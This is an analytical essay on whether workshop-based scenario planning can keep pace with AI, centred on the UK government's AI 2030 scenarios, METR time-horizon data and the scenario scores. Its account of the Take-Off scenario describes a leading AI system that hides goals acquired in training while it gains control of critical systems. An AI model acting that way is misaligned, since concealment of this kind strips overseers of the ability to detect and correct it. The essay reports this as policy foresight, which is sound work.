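# Does workshop-based scenario planning suit fast-moving AI development?

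## How intuitive logics works and why AI may not suit it

Intuitive logics is a method of scenario planning. In a series of workshops, a group lists the forces that could shape the future of an organisation or industry, picks the most important and least predictable ones, and writes a few contrasting stories about how they might turn out. The group relies on discussion and judgement rather than a model, and in the standard form of the method it gives the stories no probabilities. Companies and governments have used it for decades, mostly for plans that span many years. Critics doubt that it can keep up with artificial intelligence, where the most advanced systems may be quite different from one year to the next.

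The technique began in American military planning. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research group that worked for the US Air Force, wrote scenarios of accidental nuclear war to show planners how much of their doctrine was wishful thinking. He turned to public policy after founding the Hudson Institute in 1961. Pierre Wack, a planner at the French arm of the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, knew Kahn's work and tried the technique on France. *Scenario success criteria* (Bradfield, 2012), a doctoral thesis on how groups build scenarios, recounts that Wack's first attempt gave managers few new insights, but that the scenarios Shell's planners developed in 1971 anticipated the 1973 oil shock and established the method's reputation.

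Bradfield summarises surveys in the United States and Europe in the late 1970s and early 1980s, which found that the typical user of scenario planning was a large firm in a capital-intensive industry such as oil, chemicals, aerospace or power generation, with a planning horizon of ten years or more. Shell's 1969 exercise extended to 1985, and General Electric's 1971 scenarios extended to 1980.

Intuitive logics has no single official procedure. In *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning*, Bradfield, Wright and colleagues (2005) repeated another writer's verdict that the field was in "methodological chaos". In *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*, Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019) noted that published variants of intuitive logics run from five steps to fifteen or more. But the variants share a core, and the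 account below mostly follows the version by Kees van der Heijden, a practitioner who trained Bradfield.

### The steps, and a 6G exercise that followed them

In 2020 the University of Oulu in Finland led an exercise on how companies might make money from 6G, the planned successor to 5G mobile networks. *White Paper on Business of 6G* (Yrjölä, Ahokangas and Matinmikko-Blue, 2020) reports the exercise in enough detail to follow from start to finish. The participants came from universities, the telecoms industry, standardisation, government and industries that would use the networks. They worked by teleconference and did individual homework from January to April.

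A group begins with a focal question and a horizon year, when its scenarios end. In van der Heijden's method, the facilitator interviews the decision makers or brings them together to brainstorm, so that the scenarios address their actual concerns. At Oulu, the group spent four months on scenarios for the business of 6G in 2030–2035, which was ten to fifteen years away.

Next the group lists driving forces, the trends and pressures outside the organisation that bear on the question. *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the "Intuitive Logics" method*, a set of lecture slides by Wright, Bradfield and Cairns, presents an eight-stage version in which participants list forces alone and then together, writing each on a separate note. Its examples include the rate at which IT systems become obsolete and how far older people take up social networking. The Oulu participants found 146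 forces, with help from published trend reports by Ericsson, Huawei, the United Nations and others.

That list is too long to reason with, so the group gathers related forces into clusters. In the slides' example, the cluster "level of growth in inner-city housing" includes the stability of interest rates, the supply of cheap brownfield sites and developers' interest in the inner city. The group then describes two extreme but plausible outcomes for each cluster.

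The group then ranks the clusters by placing each on a grid of impact and predictability. The rest of the method depends on separating two kinds of high-impact cluster. A highly predictable one is a predetermined element, a development so firmly under way that it belongs in every scenario. Wack thought planners should spend much of their effort on these, since causes already at work make some of the future fairly knowable. A high-impact cluster with low predictability is a critical uncertainty, and the scenarios differ over how it turns out.

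The Oulu group called its predetermined elements "trends". One was urbanisation, with five billion people expected to live in cities by 2030. Its critical uncertainties included geopolitics, net neutrality (whether internet providers must treat all traffic alike) and the future of quantum computing. To find these uncertainties, the group looked for forces with high impact and high uncertainty, and for forces whose rankings varied most among participants.

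The line between trends and critical uncertainties is less clear than the grid suggests. The Oulu group listed "artificial intelligence rights" as a trend, which it defined as something that appears in every scenario. Yet Yrjölä and colleagues describe two opposite outcomes for this trend. AI could bring shared prosperity and fulfil human rights, or it could deepen inequality and help governments or firms deny those rights. That seems much more like a critical uncertainty. Perhaps the group meant only that AI would matter in every scenario, whichever outcome occurred, but a different group could easily have used it as an axis.

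An axis is a critical uncertainty written as a scale between two plausible extremes. The group usually picks two axes and crosses them to form a square, with one scenario for each corner. Van der Heijden's version requires the two axes to be independent. If a high value on one nearly always brings a high value on the other, the two corners that pair a high value with a low one describe worlds that nobody believes in. The group is left with two scenarios at opposite ends of a single scale, which readers tend to label "good" and "bad".

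The Oulu team had more critical uncertainties than a single two-by-two matrix could hold, so it settled on six axes and grouped them into three themes. For each theme, it chose what Yrjölä and colleagues call "two unrelated polar dimensions".

| Theme | First axis | Second axis | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| User experience | Users control resources, or society and corporations do | Services are customised, or standardised | Customer 6.0, I Robot, Smart society, Communities |
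| Business | Firms work in closed supply chains, or in open ecosystems | Existing mobile operators win the customer, or newcomers do | Edge, Telco broker, MNO6.0, Over-the-top |
| Sustainability | Power is centralised, or spread over many centres | The economy is redefined, or stagnates | Gaia, Multi-local, Dystopia, The Race |

The three pairs of axes give four scenarios each, twelve in total. Crossing all six axes would have given 64 combinations, far too many to write up. The drawback of working in pairs is that nobody had to ask, when choosing the axes, whether an axis in one theme was linked to an axis in another.

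The business theme shows the benefit of independent axes, which produce mixed scenarios that are more interesting than the two obvious ones. The obvious ones are MNO6.0, in which the existing mobile operators keep both their customers and their closed supply chains, and Edge, in which newcomers take over the customers and the networks in an open market. The mixed ones are Telco broker, in which the existing operators survive by opening up, and Over-the-top, in which internet companies win the customers while operators go on running the networks as a commodity. A telecoms manager could imagine having to work in any of the four. However, the independence of the axes was a judgement, and the white paper describes no separate test of it.

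Then the group writes the stories. Each one needs a description of the horizon year, an interpretation of present events and a consistent account of how those events lead to that future. Memorable names help people tell the scenarios apart. Many practitioners refuse to say which scenario is the most likely, and van der Heijden holds that no scenario in a set should be more likely than the others. A calculation that Bradfield takes from the forecaster Harold Linstone gives one reason for caution. If a story consists of twenty independent events, each with a 90 per cent chance of happening, the whole story has only about a 12 per cent chance of coming true (0.9 to the power of 20).

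Oulu departed from this rule and had its teams judge how probable, plausible and desirable each scenario was. The teams largely rated the same scenarios as probable and plausible. In the business theme, these were MNO6.0 and Over-the-top, the two in which supply chains stay closed. The teams preferred Edge, and they rarely thought their preferred scenarios were probable.

The last step is to work out the scenarios' implications. A group can stress-test a plan, which means checking how it would fare in each scenario. The slides show a simple grid for this, with strategic options down one side and scenarios across the top. Oulu took a narrower approach, working backwards from the preferred futures to the technologies they would need and then drawing up strategic rules for two of its twelve scenarios. Under these rules, an existing operator in MNO6.0 should never give up its radio spectrum or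 its customer data. A new operator in Edge should start locally, use the cheapest spectrum it can find, and be ready to leave the network business and become a virtual operator.

The group also named signposts, events that would show which scenario was arriving. They included the order in which new kinds of 6G business appear and the outcome of competition between platforms. The white paper's discussion gives no dates or thresholds for these signposts, so it would be hard to tell later whether one had been passed.

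### Limits that management scholars had already found

People doubted the method long before it was applied to AI. The most direct assessment is by Wright, Bradfield and Cairns (2013), in *Does the intuitive logics method – and its recent enhancements – produce "effective" scenarios?* They reviewed the literature and identified three objectives of scenario work: understanding the causes that lead from one event to another, challenging conventional thinking in an organisation, and improving its decisions. They then asked which of these the basic method and its newer variants serve.

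They answered that these scenario methods are designed to serve the first two objectives, and that only one variant directly addressed the third. That variant adds multi-attribute value analysis, a way of scoring options against several goals at once. The planners list their objectives, rank every combination of strategy and scenario on each objective, add up the ranks and provisionally choose the strategy that does best overall. Without an addition like this, the standard eight stages end when the storylines are written, and the managers have to get from four stories to a decision on their own. Wright and colleagues therefore called the term "scenario planning" a misnomer.

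This finding is about design, and a method designed to challenge people's thinking may still fail to do so. The same three scholars give a reason to expect that it often will. In intuitive logics, participants reason forwards, from present causes to future effects. Wright and colleagues observe in their slides that people find this direction easier, but that it produces scenarios which are "plausible but not very surprising", because participants rely on familiar causal models and whatever is in the news. In one remedy, which they call backwards logic, the group starts from an extreme outcome for the organisation, such as a collapse in its cash flow, and asks what could have caused it. The group then tries to make the outcome more extreme and repeats the question.

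Derbyshire and Wright (2017) made a related criticism in *Augmenting the intuitive logics scenario planning method for a more comprehensive analysis*. They found that in practice the method focuses too much on what Aristotle called efficient causes, roughly the events or agents that set a change in motion, and too little on the other kinds of cause he distinguished.

Researchers have also criticized how groups choose the axes. Bradfield cites van 't Klooster and van Asselt, who observed scenario groups and concluded that the axes came less from deep analysis than from negotiation within the group. He also warns that when participants cut a long list of forces down to two, they may drop the ones they know little about. Bringing in specialists only partly solves this, since some of the practitioners he reviews say that experts can be unwilling to consider other developments in their own field.

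Bradfield observed groups of MBA students building scenarios for a theoretical client. He concluded that a group that compresses the process into a short period is likely to think superficially and end up recombining what everyone already knew. The result may not fully apply to managers, who have money at stake, but it still matters here because speeding up the workshops is the obvious response to a fast-moving subject.

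### Four conditions, and the objection from AI to each

The steps work best when four conditions hold. Practitioners do not usually list these conditions, but they follow from what each step requires of the group. For each one, there is an argument that AI development does not meet it.

1. The driving forces hold still for about as long as the scenarios stay in use. A group ranks its forces once, early on, and everything afterwards depends on that ranking until the next revision. The interval from the start of one exercise to the start of its next revision is the workshop cycle. Urbanisation will not change direction in the middle of one. The objection is that the forces around AI do change between workshops: a new system or a sudden policy reversal could reorder the ranking before the stories are finished. Managers would then be planning around last year's uncertainties.

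2. The participants understand the forces they are ranking. Wright and Cairns (2020), in *Does the facilitator of a scenario development activity need substantive knowledge* *of the focal topic?*, answer that such knowledge is not crucial for the facilitator, which leaves the group and its advisers to supply it. Oulu could call on people who build mobile networks. With AI, the objection runs, few people have the technical knowledge to judge what the most advanced systems can do or what they may do next, and many of those few work for the developers. A ministry or an insurance company would fill its workshop with people who are guessing. If they disagreed widely about a force, as Oulu's participants did about theirs, the disagreement might reflect only how little they knew.

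3. The axes can vary independently. Most AI scenario sets use capability, meaning what the most advanced systems can do, as one of their axes. Critics reply that capability pulls the other uncertainties along with it. Very capable systems would probably also change employment, military power and the pressure on governments to regulate, so a corner that combines them with an undisturbed economy may be a world that could not exist. A square drawn on such axes would have fewer than four usable corners.

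4. A coherent story can carry the change. Every scenario has to lead from the present to the horizon year through causes that its readers accept. Intuitive logics does not rule out a discontinuity, a sharp break from trend, and some of the writers whom Bradfield reviews advise putting a major one into at least one scenario of every set. Wright and colleagues acknowledged in 2019, however, that some events arrive with no apparent evidence for them in the present. The objection is that AI may bring a break of this sort, above all through a take-off, a rapid acceleration that begins when AI systems do much of the research on AI. A group that insists on plausible steps might leave the take-off out, and a group that includes it might lose its readers. Kahn knew the difficulty in 1967, when he and Anthony Wiener wrote that history is likely to produce scenarios most observers would find implausible,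 sometimes even in retrospect.

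## The UK government's AI 2030 scenarios, built in 2023 and revised in 2026

Testing whether driving forces stay the same between workshops requires two exercises on the same question, some years apart. In 2023 the UK's Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, built a set of scenarios for AI in 2030. It published a revised set, also for 2030, in June 2026.

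### How the office built the first set

The Government Office for Science consulted experts between April and September 2023. It worked quickly to have results ready for the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted in November, and warned readers that it might have missed evidence or perspectives as a result. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025) explains the method, a hybrid of expert workshops and morphological analysis. The workshops closely followed the steps of intuitive logics. Morphological analysis means listing every combination of outcomes across several uncertainties and striking out those that look inconsistent.

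Staff and experts began with 27 narrow uncertainties, such as whether AI systems would be able to improve themselves and how much conflict there would be in the world. They grouped these into five critical uncertainties: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitical context. Each became an axis with two plausible extremes. At the low end of the capability axis, AI in 2030 could still manage only "call and response" under human oversight. The high end was an early artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs at human level or better across most cognitive tasks. It could also set its own goals and improve itself.

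Five axes with two ends each produce 32 combinations. The office checked each outcome against every outcome on the other four axes, 40 pairs in all, looking for pairs that made no sense together. Ruling out one pair removes eight combinations, because the other three axes could have gone either way, so a few judgements can shorten the list a great deal. Thirteen combinations remained. The experts voted on these, and the office wrote up the five that seemed diverse and interesting enough. Unlike Oulu's method, this procedure compares every axis with every other.

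The table below lists the five, with the scenario that the office later named as the closest match in its 2026 set.

| 2023 scenario | What happens by 2030 | Closest 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Progress is slower than many expected, and investors look elsewhere | Slow Burn |
| AI "Wild West" | Many different owners run moderately capable systems, and misuse is widespread | Open Frontier |
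| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Tech giants deploy capable but narrow systems that replace workers, and the public objects | Transformation Economy |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | A company claims to have built AGI, and nobody can test it fully | Take-Off |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Open-source developers release powerful autonomous agents, which cause accidents and help attackers | Merged into Take-Off |

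The office also listed four predetermined elements, developments that it considered more certain and assumed in every scenario. The most advanced models would keep getting more capable, a few companies would stay at or near the frontier, AI would worsen existing harms such as disinformation, and online services would keep adding machine learning.

### What readers had in October 2023

The full report is dated January 2024, but the office did not put it online until 28 April 2025, as Digital Policy Alert's *Government Office for Science published AI 2030 Scenarios report* confirms. The report warns that parts of the scenarios "may also soon become dated", so the fifteen-month delay looks like strong evidence for the critics.

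The delay mattered less because the scenarios were already public. *Future risks of frontier AI*, a discussion paper from the Government Office for Science in October 2023, contained all five, each with a narrative, an outcome for every critical uncertainty and a list of policy questions. The paper also outlined the hybrid method and promised the full report "shortly". Civil servants could therefore start using the scenarios about a month after the consultation ended.

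The later report added scores from 1 to 5 for each scenario on each axis, an account of how the office reduced 32 combinations to five scenarios, and the findings of a small public engagement exercise. An outsider would need most of this to check the office's reasoning or rebuild the scenarios with newer evidence. So the scenarios reached their users quickly, but outsiders had to wait a year and a half to examine how they were built.

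### What the office changed in 2026

The Government Office for Science revised the scenarios with the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, and the department responsible for technology. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) reports that the team reviewed the five critical uncertainties, decided that they still covered the main questions and "broadly" kept them. The team made three adjustments after feedback from peer reviewers. It added labour displacement as a sixth critical uncertainty, because the old heading for use had mixed up how widely people use AI with how AI affects jobs. It moved constraints, such as shortages of chips or data, under capability, which they affect more directly. It also renamed several headings, changing "safety" to "security" and "level and distribution of use" to "adoption".

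None of these adjustments answers an event in the world. A careful reviewer could have asked for all of them in 2023.

The narrower uncertainties within each heading changed more. The 2026 list has 28. New entries include continual learning (whether a system can go on learning after its release) and how much access and autonomy people grant to AI systems. Four entries now concern only jobs. The list no longer includes professional skills in the UK or the link between AI diplomacy and cooperation on climate change. The team also rewrote the evidence for every heading from scratch, along with all the scenario narratives.

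An annex to the report explains how each scenario changed. The office changed AI Disappoints to Slow Burn because it considers AI "unlikely to conclusively disappoint", even if the highest capabilities take longer to arrive. The 2026 narrative focuses more on companies finding new uses for the systems they already have. The office lowered the adoption score from 2 to 1 to reflect the least adoption it now considers plausible. According to the annex, the access score rose from 1 to 2, but the score in the scenario itself is 3.

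Of the 2023 scenarios, AI Disappoints is the one that events have most clearly overtaken. In it, AI systems in 2030 still struggle with complex reasoning, and only organisations that have overcome practical barriers use even semi-autonomous agents. By June 2026 the office was writing that AI systems already worked with high autonomy and surpassed experts in some domains. AI had moved past the most pessimistic scenario about four years before 2030. A department that had used it to check a policy for 2030 would have been planning for less capable AI than its staff could already buy.

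AI Wild West became Open Frontier, and its capability score fell from 3 to 1. The office explains that the scenario now represents a slowdown in progress rather than a continuation. The new version also gives more space to the benefits of open-weight systems, which anyone can download and run.

The original Wild West scenario prepared readers for the rise of Chinese open-weight models better than the expert opinion published alongside it. In October 2023, most of the experts whom the office consulted thought that open-source models would not catch up with the leading companies, and the office named Amazon and Apple as possible new competitors at the frontier. In Wild West, however, authoritarian states release some of the most advanced models, and people in the UK increasingly use them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system that had cost far less to train than its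 Western rivals. According to the office's 2026 account, China has since taken the lead in open-weight systems, and open-weight models trail closed models of equal capability by about three months. The scenario matches these events only loosely, because DeepSeek is a company rather than a state.

The scenario AI Disrupts the Workforce became Transformation Economy in the 2026 revision. The office raised its adoption score from 3 to 5 because many firms would have to adopt AI before large numbers of people lost their jobs, but that was equally true in 2023. The office also lowered the capability score from 4 to 3, a change the annex doesn't mention.

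The two scenarios with the most capable AI overlapped, so the office merged Unpredictable Advanced AI into Knife's Edge and renamed the result Take-Off. It also lowered the safety score from 4 to 1. The 4 had been odd, since evaluators in that scenario could not tell whether the system was hiding its behaviour from them. Concealment is now the main danger in Take-Off, where the leading system has picked up goals during training and hides them while it gains control over critical systems.

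Augmented Growth is the only scenario the office describes as entirely new. In it, AI can do most of a remote employee's work, but humans stay involved in most tasks, the labour market adapts and allies agree on safety standards. The office left out any largely favourable future in 2023 because most of its experts believed that good outcomes would require government action, and the scenarios assumed none. It added this one in 2026 because it wanted a more balanced picture.

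Only some of these changes therefore support the objection. The office changed Slow Burn because AI had advanced. Many of the other changes corrected scores, removed an overlap or softened the overall tone of the scenarios, and the office would have had reason to make them even if AI had not advanced since 2023.

### How far AI can move in one workshop cycle

The office's 2026 report quantifies the objection by citing a measure from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an American non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, called the *time horizon*. It is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. METR records how long skilled people take over each task in a large collection, runs an AI system on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the system's chance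 of success from the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

According to the Government Office for Science, the time horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is about a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or one doubling every 3.1 months.

The starting date may be a year too late. The table in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for the original version of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. If the count starts then, the same 7.5 doublings took 35 months, or about 4.7 months each.

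The office may have written the wrong year, but its date is also defensible. METR gives almost the same figure, 3.6 minutes, for a version of GPT-4 from November 2023. The time horizon seems to have barely moved in GPT-4's first year, so "about 4 minutes" is a fair description of March 2024 as well. A calculation that starts after this flat stretch gives a faster rate than one that includes it. METR's own estimates are also faster for later starting points, with the time horizon doubling every 89 days for models since 2024, every 131 days since 2023, and every 196 days since 2019.

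Elsewhere in its 2026 report, the office uses the oldest and slowest of these rates, a doubling about every seven months. This conflicts with its claim of a rise from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours by February 2026. At the seven-month rate, 4 minutes would have become about 40 minutes over that period.

The office's first consultation lasted six months. The office gives no start date for the revision, but it published the second set of scenarios 38 months after the first consultation began, so three years is a reasonable round figure for its workshop cycle. The table shows how far the time horizon would grow over each period.

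| Doubling time | In a six-month project | In a three-year cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (starting in March 2024) | 2 doublings, or 4 times | 12 doublings, or about 4,100 times |
| 4 months | 1.5 doublings, or 2.8 times | 9 doublings, or 512 times |
| 4.7 months (starting in March 2023) | 1.3 doublings, or 2.4 times | 7.7 doublings, or about 200 times |
| 7 months (the trend since 2019) | 0.9 doublings, or 1.8 times | 5.1 doublings, or about 35 times |

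A doubling time of four months is a sensible middle case. It lies between the two results above, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had already suggested that progress might have sped up to that rate in 2024. At that rate, the tasks AI can complete nearly triple in length while a group is still holding its workshops, and they are about 500 times as long by the time the group starts again.

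The time horizon grew less evenly than the averages suggest. It hardly moved while the office was consulting its experts in 2023, if the two GPT-4 figures are a fair guide, and most of the growth came afterwards. In April 2025, the month the full report went online, METR added OpenAI's o3 to its tracker. It now estimates o3's time horizon at 121 minutes, about five doublings above GPT-4's. The office's workshops were fast enough for 2023, but the office then left the results unrevised for too long. Shorter cycles are the natural remedy, though they have drawbacks of their own.

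### What the time horizon leaves out

These numbers come from a narrow range of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that a two-hour time horizon does not mean that a system works alone for two hours, or can do everything a professional does in that time. The human times come from skilled people who are new to the project, so an employee who already knows the project might need much less time. AI systems also do worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

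METR has looked for the same pattern in other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential growth but very different time horizons, and it expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Growth of 500 times in software therefore does not imply comparable growth in hospitals or courts. Time horizons also do not measure most of the office's axes, such as adoption and global cooperation.

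The estimates are also imprecise, particularly for the longest tasks. METR has measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer, and it estimates the rest. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has an estimated time horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes, a range of about two doublings. When METR revised its task collection in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and one GPT-4 estimate fell by 57 per cent.

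The best systems have since exceeded the range the test can measure reliably. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the task collection as "nearly saturated". On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the tracker, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people at least that long. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that relays press coverage, gives the model's result as "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

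The office's figure of 12 hours is below the 16-hour limit. Even if it were off by two doublings, more than five would remain between 2023 and 2026, which is ample to support the objection. Projecting the trend forward is riskier. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January figures, interprets them as growth of about ten times a year but predicts a slower pace from 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) will by then already take up a sizeable share of AI companies' spending on computing.

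### Whether the axes outlasted the evidence

Defenders of the method can accept all of this and reply that scenarios do not depend on last year's test results, because a group that chooses good axes can replace the evidence and keep the structure. The Government Office for Science designed its 2026 scenarios on this principle. They focus on outcomes in 2030, such as which cognitive tasks humans would still do better than machines, and avoid describing particular AI models, which would soon be out of date.

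The record gives this reply some support. Between the two editions, chatbots developed into agents that carry out long tasks, investment in AI rose sharply, China became a serious competitor, and US policy shifted its emphasis from safety to growth. All of these developments fit under the headings the office chose in 2023, so a department that had tracked capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics would have been watching the right things. The objection was wrong in this case if it means that a fast-moving field will reorder a group's list of uncertainties before the scenarios are finished.

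But the test was weaker than it looks. Although the office describes its 2026 method as the same as before, the second team started with the existing list, which it reviewed, kept and edited. People who begin with a reasonable list tend to keep it. The elimination of combinations and the expert vote appear only in the account of the original exercise, even though six axes would have produced 64 combinations to sort. A group that arrived at the same headings without having seen the 2023 list would have provided much better evidence.

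The headings are also so broad that it is hard to imagine what could have removed them. How rapidly AI will improve remains an open question unless progress halts completely, and whether nations will cooperate also stays open. One of Oulu's axes, by contrast, was whether existing mobile operators or newcomers would win the customer, which events can settle. The broader axes last because they are close to a list of the subject's main topics. Such a list helps a group avoid forgetting a whole area, but almost any educated person could have written one in 2023 that would have lasted just as well.

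The meanings of the positions along the capability axis went out of date. The next table compares how each edition describes AI in 2030 at three scores.

| Capability score | 2023 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI struggles with tasks of several steps and usually needs close oversight | AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in software and cybersecurity, but struggles with open-ended work |
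| 3 | AI produces convincing long videos, cloned voices and text that nobody can identify as machine-made | AI can do most tasks of a remote worker, including some that would take a person a month or longer |
| 5 | A system that its developer calls AGI can do almost any cognitive task and may be able to improve itself | AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and automated AI research speeds up progress |

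A capability score of 1 in the 2026 scenarios describes more capable AI than a score of 3 did in 2023. When Wild West became Open Frontier, its score fell from 3 to 1 even though the AI in the scenario became much more capable. The 2026 score of 3 seems much closer to the 2023 score of 5 than to the 2023 score of 3. The office tells readers to interpret the scores relative to the present, and notes that even a 1 means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. But a scale that moves with the present cannot show whether the scenarios have held up. If one department tested a policy against "low capability" in 2024 and another did so in 2026, they assumed different levels of AI capability.

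The lower end of the new scale may also soon be out of date. In the slowest of the 2026 trajectories, AI in 2030 completes software tasks that would take an experienced person "days". If that means three eight-hour days, the tasks take 24 hours, one doubling above the 12 hours of February 2026. The trend would have reached that length in June, the month of publication, at four months a doubling, or in September at seven months. The middle trajectory, which the office presents as a continuation of current trends, has AI completing tasks of a month or longer by 2030. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings above 12. The trend would reach that length in May 2027 at the faster rate and in spring 2028 at the slower one.

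The comparison is rough because METR counts a task as within reach if the system succeeds half the time, whereas the office describes AI that rarely makes errors and can do work far outside software. The office also states that it did not extrapolate from any single benchmark. Some users nevertheless no longer consider low capability plausible. When the health department adapted the 2026 scenarios, it took advanced AI as given, so capability became a predetermined element instead of a critical uncertainty.

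A department that uses either set should therefore record the description it tested against, and that description's date, along with the score. This is easy with the 2026 report, because an annex describes the three capability trajectories in full, separately from the scenarios.

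## Does AI capability determine the other axes? The UK scenario scores

The standard form of intuitive logics needs axes that can vary independently. The UK's 2026 scenarios have six: capability, distribution and model access (who develops the best systems and who can use them), security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. The objection is that capability drives the other five. If it does, the five scenarios differ mainly in capability despite having six axes, and they amount to weak, middling and powerful AI with the consequences expected at each level. A department that tested a policy against all five scenarios would learn how well the policy works as AI becomes more capable, but very little about how well it works if, say, international cooperation collapses.

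### How the office links capability to the other axes

The Government Office for Science provides much of the evidence for the critics' case. It writes in its glossary that axes should "be independent of each other", but in an annex it describes how they affect one another and links capability to each of the other five. Building the most capable systems takes vast amounts of data and computing power, so a few large companies would probably control access to them. Safety measures tend to lag behind capability. Powerful AI encourages states to race each other. People use capable systems more, and those systems replace more workers. The office also lists as a limitation that the scenarios generally assume higher capability will drive higher adoption, because reliable systems have more uses and earn more trust.

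The office's method never met the standard in its glossary. In 2023 the office ruled out 19 of its 32 combinations, which it would have had no reason to do if the axes had been fully independent. Morphological analysis still works when axes are linked, because the links remove only some of the combinations. A two-by-two matrix is more fragile because one impossible corner removes a quarter of the scenarios. A link between capability and another axis therefore does little harm to the UK scenarios unless capability largely determines the outcome on that axis.

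The links are weaker than that, and some run the other way. In Open Frontier, a lack of cooperation limits capability, because export controls and a conflict in East Asia restrict the supply of computing power and slow AI progress after 2028. Other links partly cancel out. Capability increases adoption directly, but the office expects more capable AI to be less secure. It also expects people to trust insecure AI less and give it less autonomy, which would limit both adoption and job losses. The office qualifies many of its links, writing for instance that highly capable systems could set off an arms race but could "also mobilise cooperation".

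Events since 2023 provide a rough check. The office expects higher capability to concentrate access, but it notes that the gap between open-weight and closed models narrowed during a period of rapid progress. Adoption rose with capability, but much more slowly. The share of British businesses using AI has more than doubled since late 2023, while the software tasks that AI can complete have become about 200 times as long. Only about a quarter of firms use AI, and fewer than a third of employees in those firms use it. Hiring has slowed more sharply in entry-level jobs and in those most exposed to AI, but the office finds little robust evidence that AI is the cause.

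### What the scores show

On the office's five-point scale, a 5 for distribution means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier and that open-weight systems are about as capable as closed ones. A 5 for displacement means that AI mostly replaces workers instead of assisting them.

| 2026 scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
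| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The next table uses correlation to show how closely each axis's scores rise and fall with capability. Correlations run from −1, where one score falls in exact proportion as the other rises, through 0, where there is no straight-line relationship, to +1, where both rise in exact proportion. The 2023 column uses the scores in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which had no separate axis for displacement. The last column leaves out Take-Off.

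| Axis | 2023 set | 2026 set | 2026 set without Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | +0.22 | −0.64 | −0.71 |
| Security | −0.24 | −0.33 | +0.69 |
| Adoption | +0.49 | +0.67 | +0.85 |
| Displacement | – | +0.76 | +0.45 |
| Cooperation | −0.79 | −0.29 | +0.17 |

The 2026 column initially appears to support the objection. All five correlations have the sign expected from the office's annex, and those for displacement and adoption are high.

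But with only five scenarios, high correlations often arise by chance. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation on one axis that a straight-line relationship with the other can account for. In the 2026 set, capability accounts for an average of 32 per cent of the variation on the other five axes. In the 2023 set, the average was 24 per cent. Shuffling each axis's scores at random among the five scenarios would give an expected average of 25 per cent. By this measure, capability is barely more related to the other axes than random scores would be.

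Displacement is a stronger candidate for the dominant axis. On average, it accounts for 46 per cent of the variation on the other five axes, including capability. This makes sense because job losses mostly result from other things the office scores, such as how capable AI is and how widely firms use it. Scoring displacement separately is useful, since Augmented Growth combines high adoption with few job losses, but it added less variety than readers might expect from the axis's label.

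The correlations also reflect the office's choices rather than the world. The office wrote five contrasting scenarios out of the many that six axes allow, and another five would have given different figures. Between the two editions, the correlation between capability and distribution went from slightly positive to strongly negative, even though open-weight models had been catching up. The office also scored distribution inconsistently for Slow Burn, and using the annex's 2 instead of the 3 weakens the correlation from −0.64 to −0.47.

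Removing Take-Off has the largest effect. The correlation between capability and security changes from −0.33 to +0.69, so more capable AI tends to be more secure in the other four scenarios. The correlation between capability and cooperation becomes slightly positive. Higher capability is therefore associated with lower security and cooperation only when Take-Off is included.

### Different outcomes at the same capability

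The better test is to compare scenarios with the same capability score, which the office's set allows twice.

Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, and the office describes their AI systems in almost the same words. Adoption is 1 in Slow Burn and 3 in Open Frontier. In Slow Burn, legal liability, unreliable systems and public opposition hold firms back, so they adopt AI about as gradually as they adopted electricity in the early twentieth century. In Open Frontier, they adopt it at the pace of the early internet, because open-weight models are cheap and easy to adapt. Those models also help attackers, so security scores 2 in Open Frontier, compared with 4 in Slow Burn.

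Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both score 3 for capability, and again their AI systems are nearly identical, but their economies differ. In Augmented Growth, custom, law and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Unemployment stays stable and wages rise. In Transformation Economy, employers hand whole projects to AI, unemployment rises to recession levels, and only half of the displaced workers find new jobs. Cooperation scores 5 in Augmented Growth, where earlier accidents and misuse led allies to agree on safety standards, and 1 in Transformation Economy.

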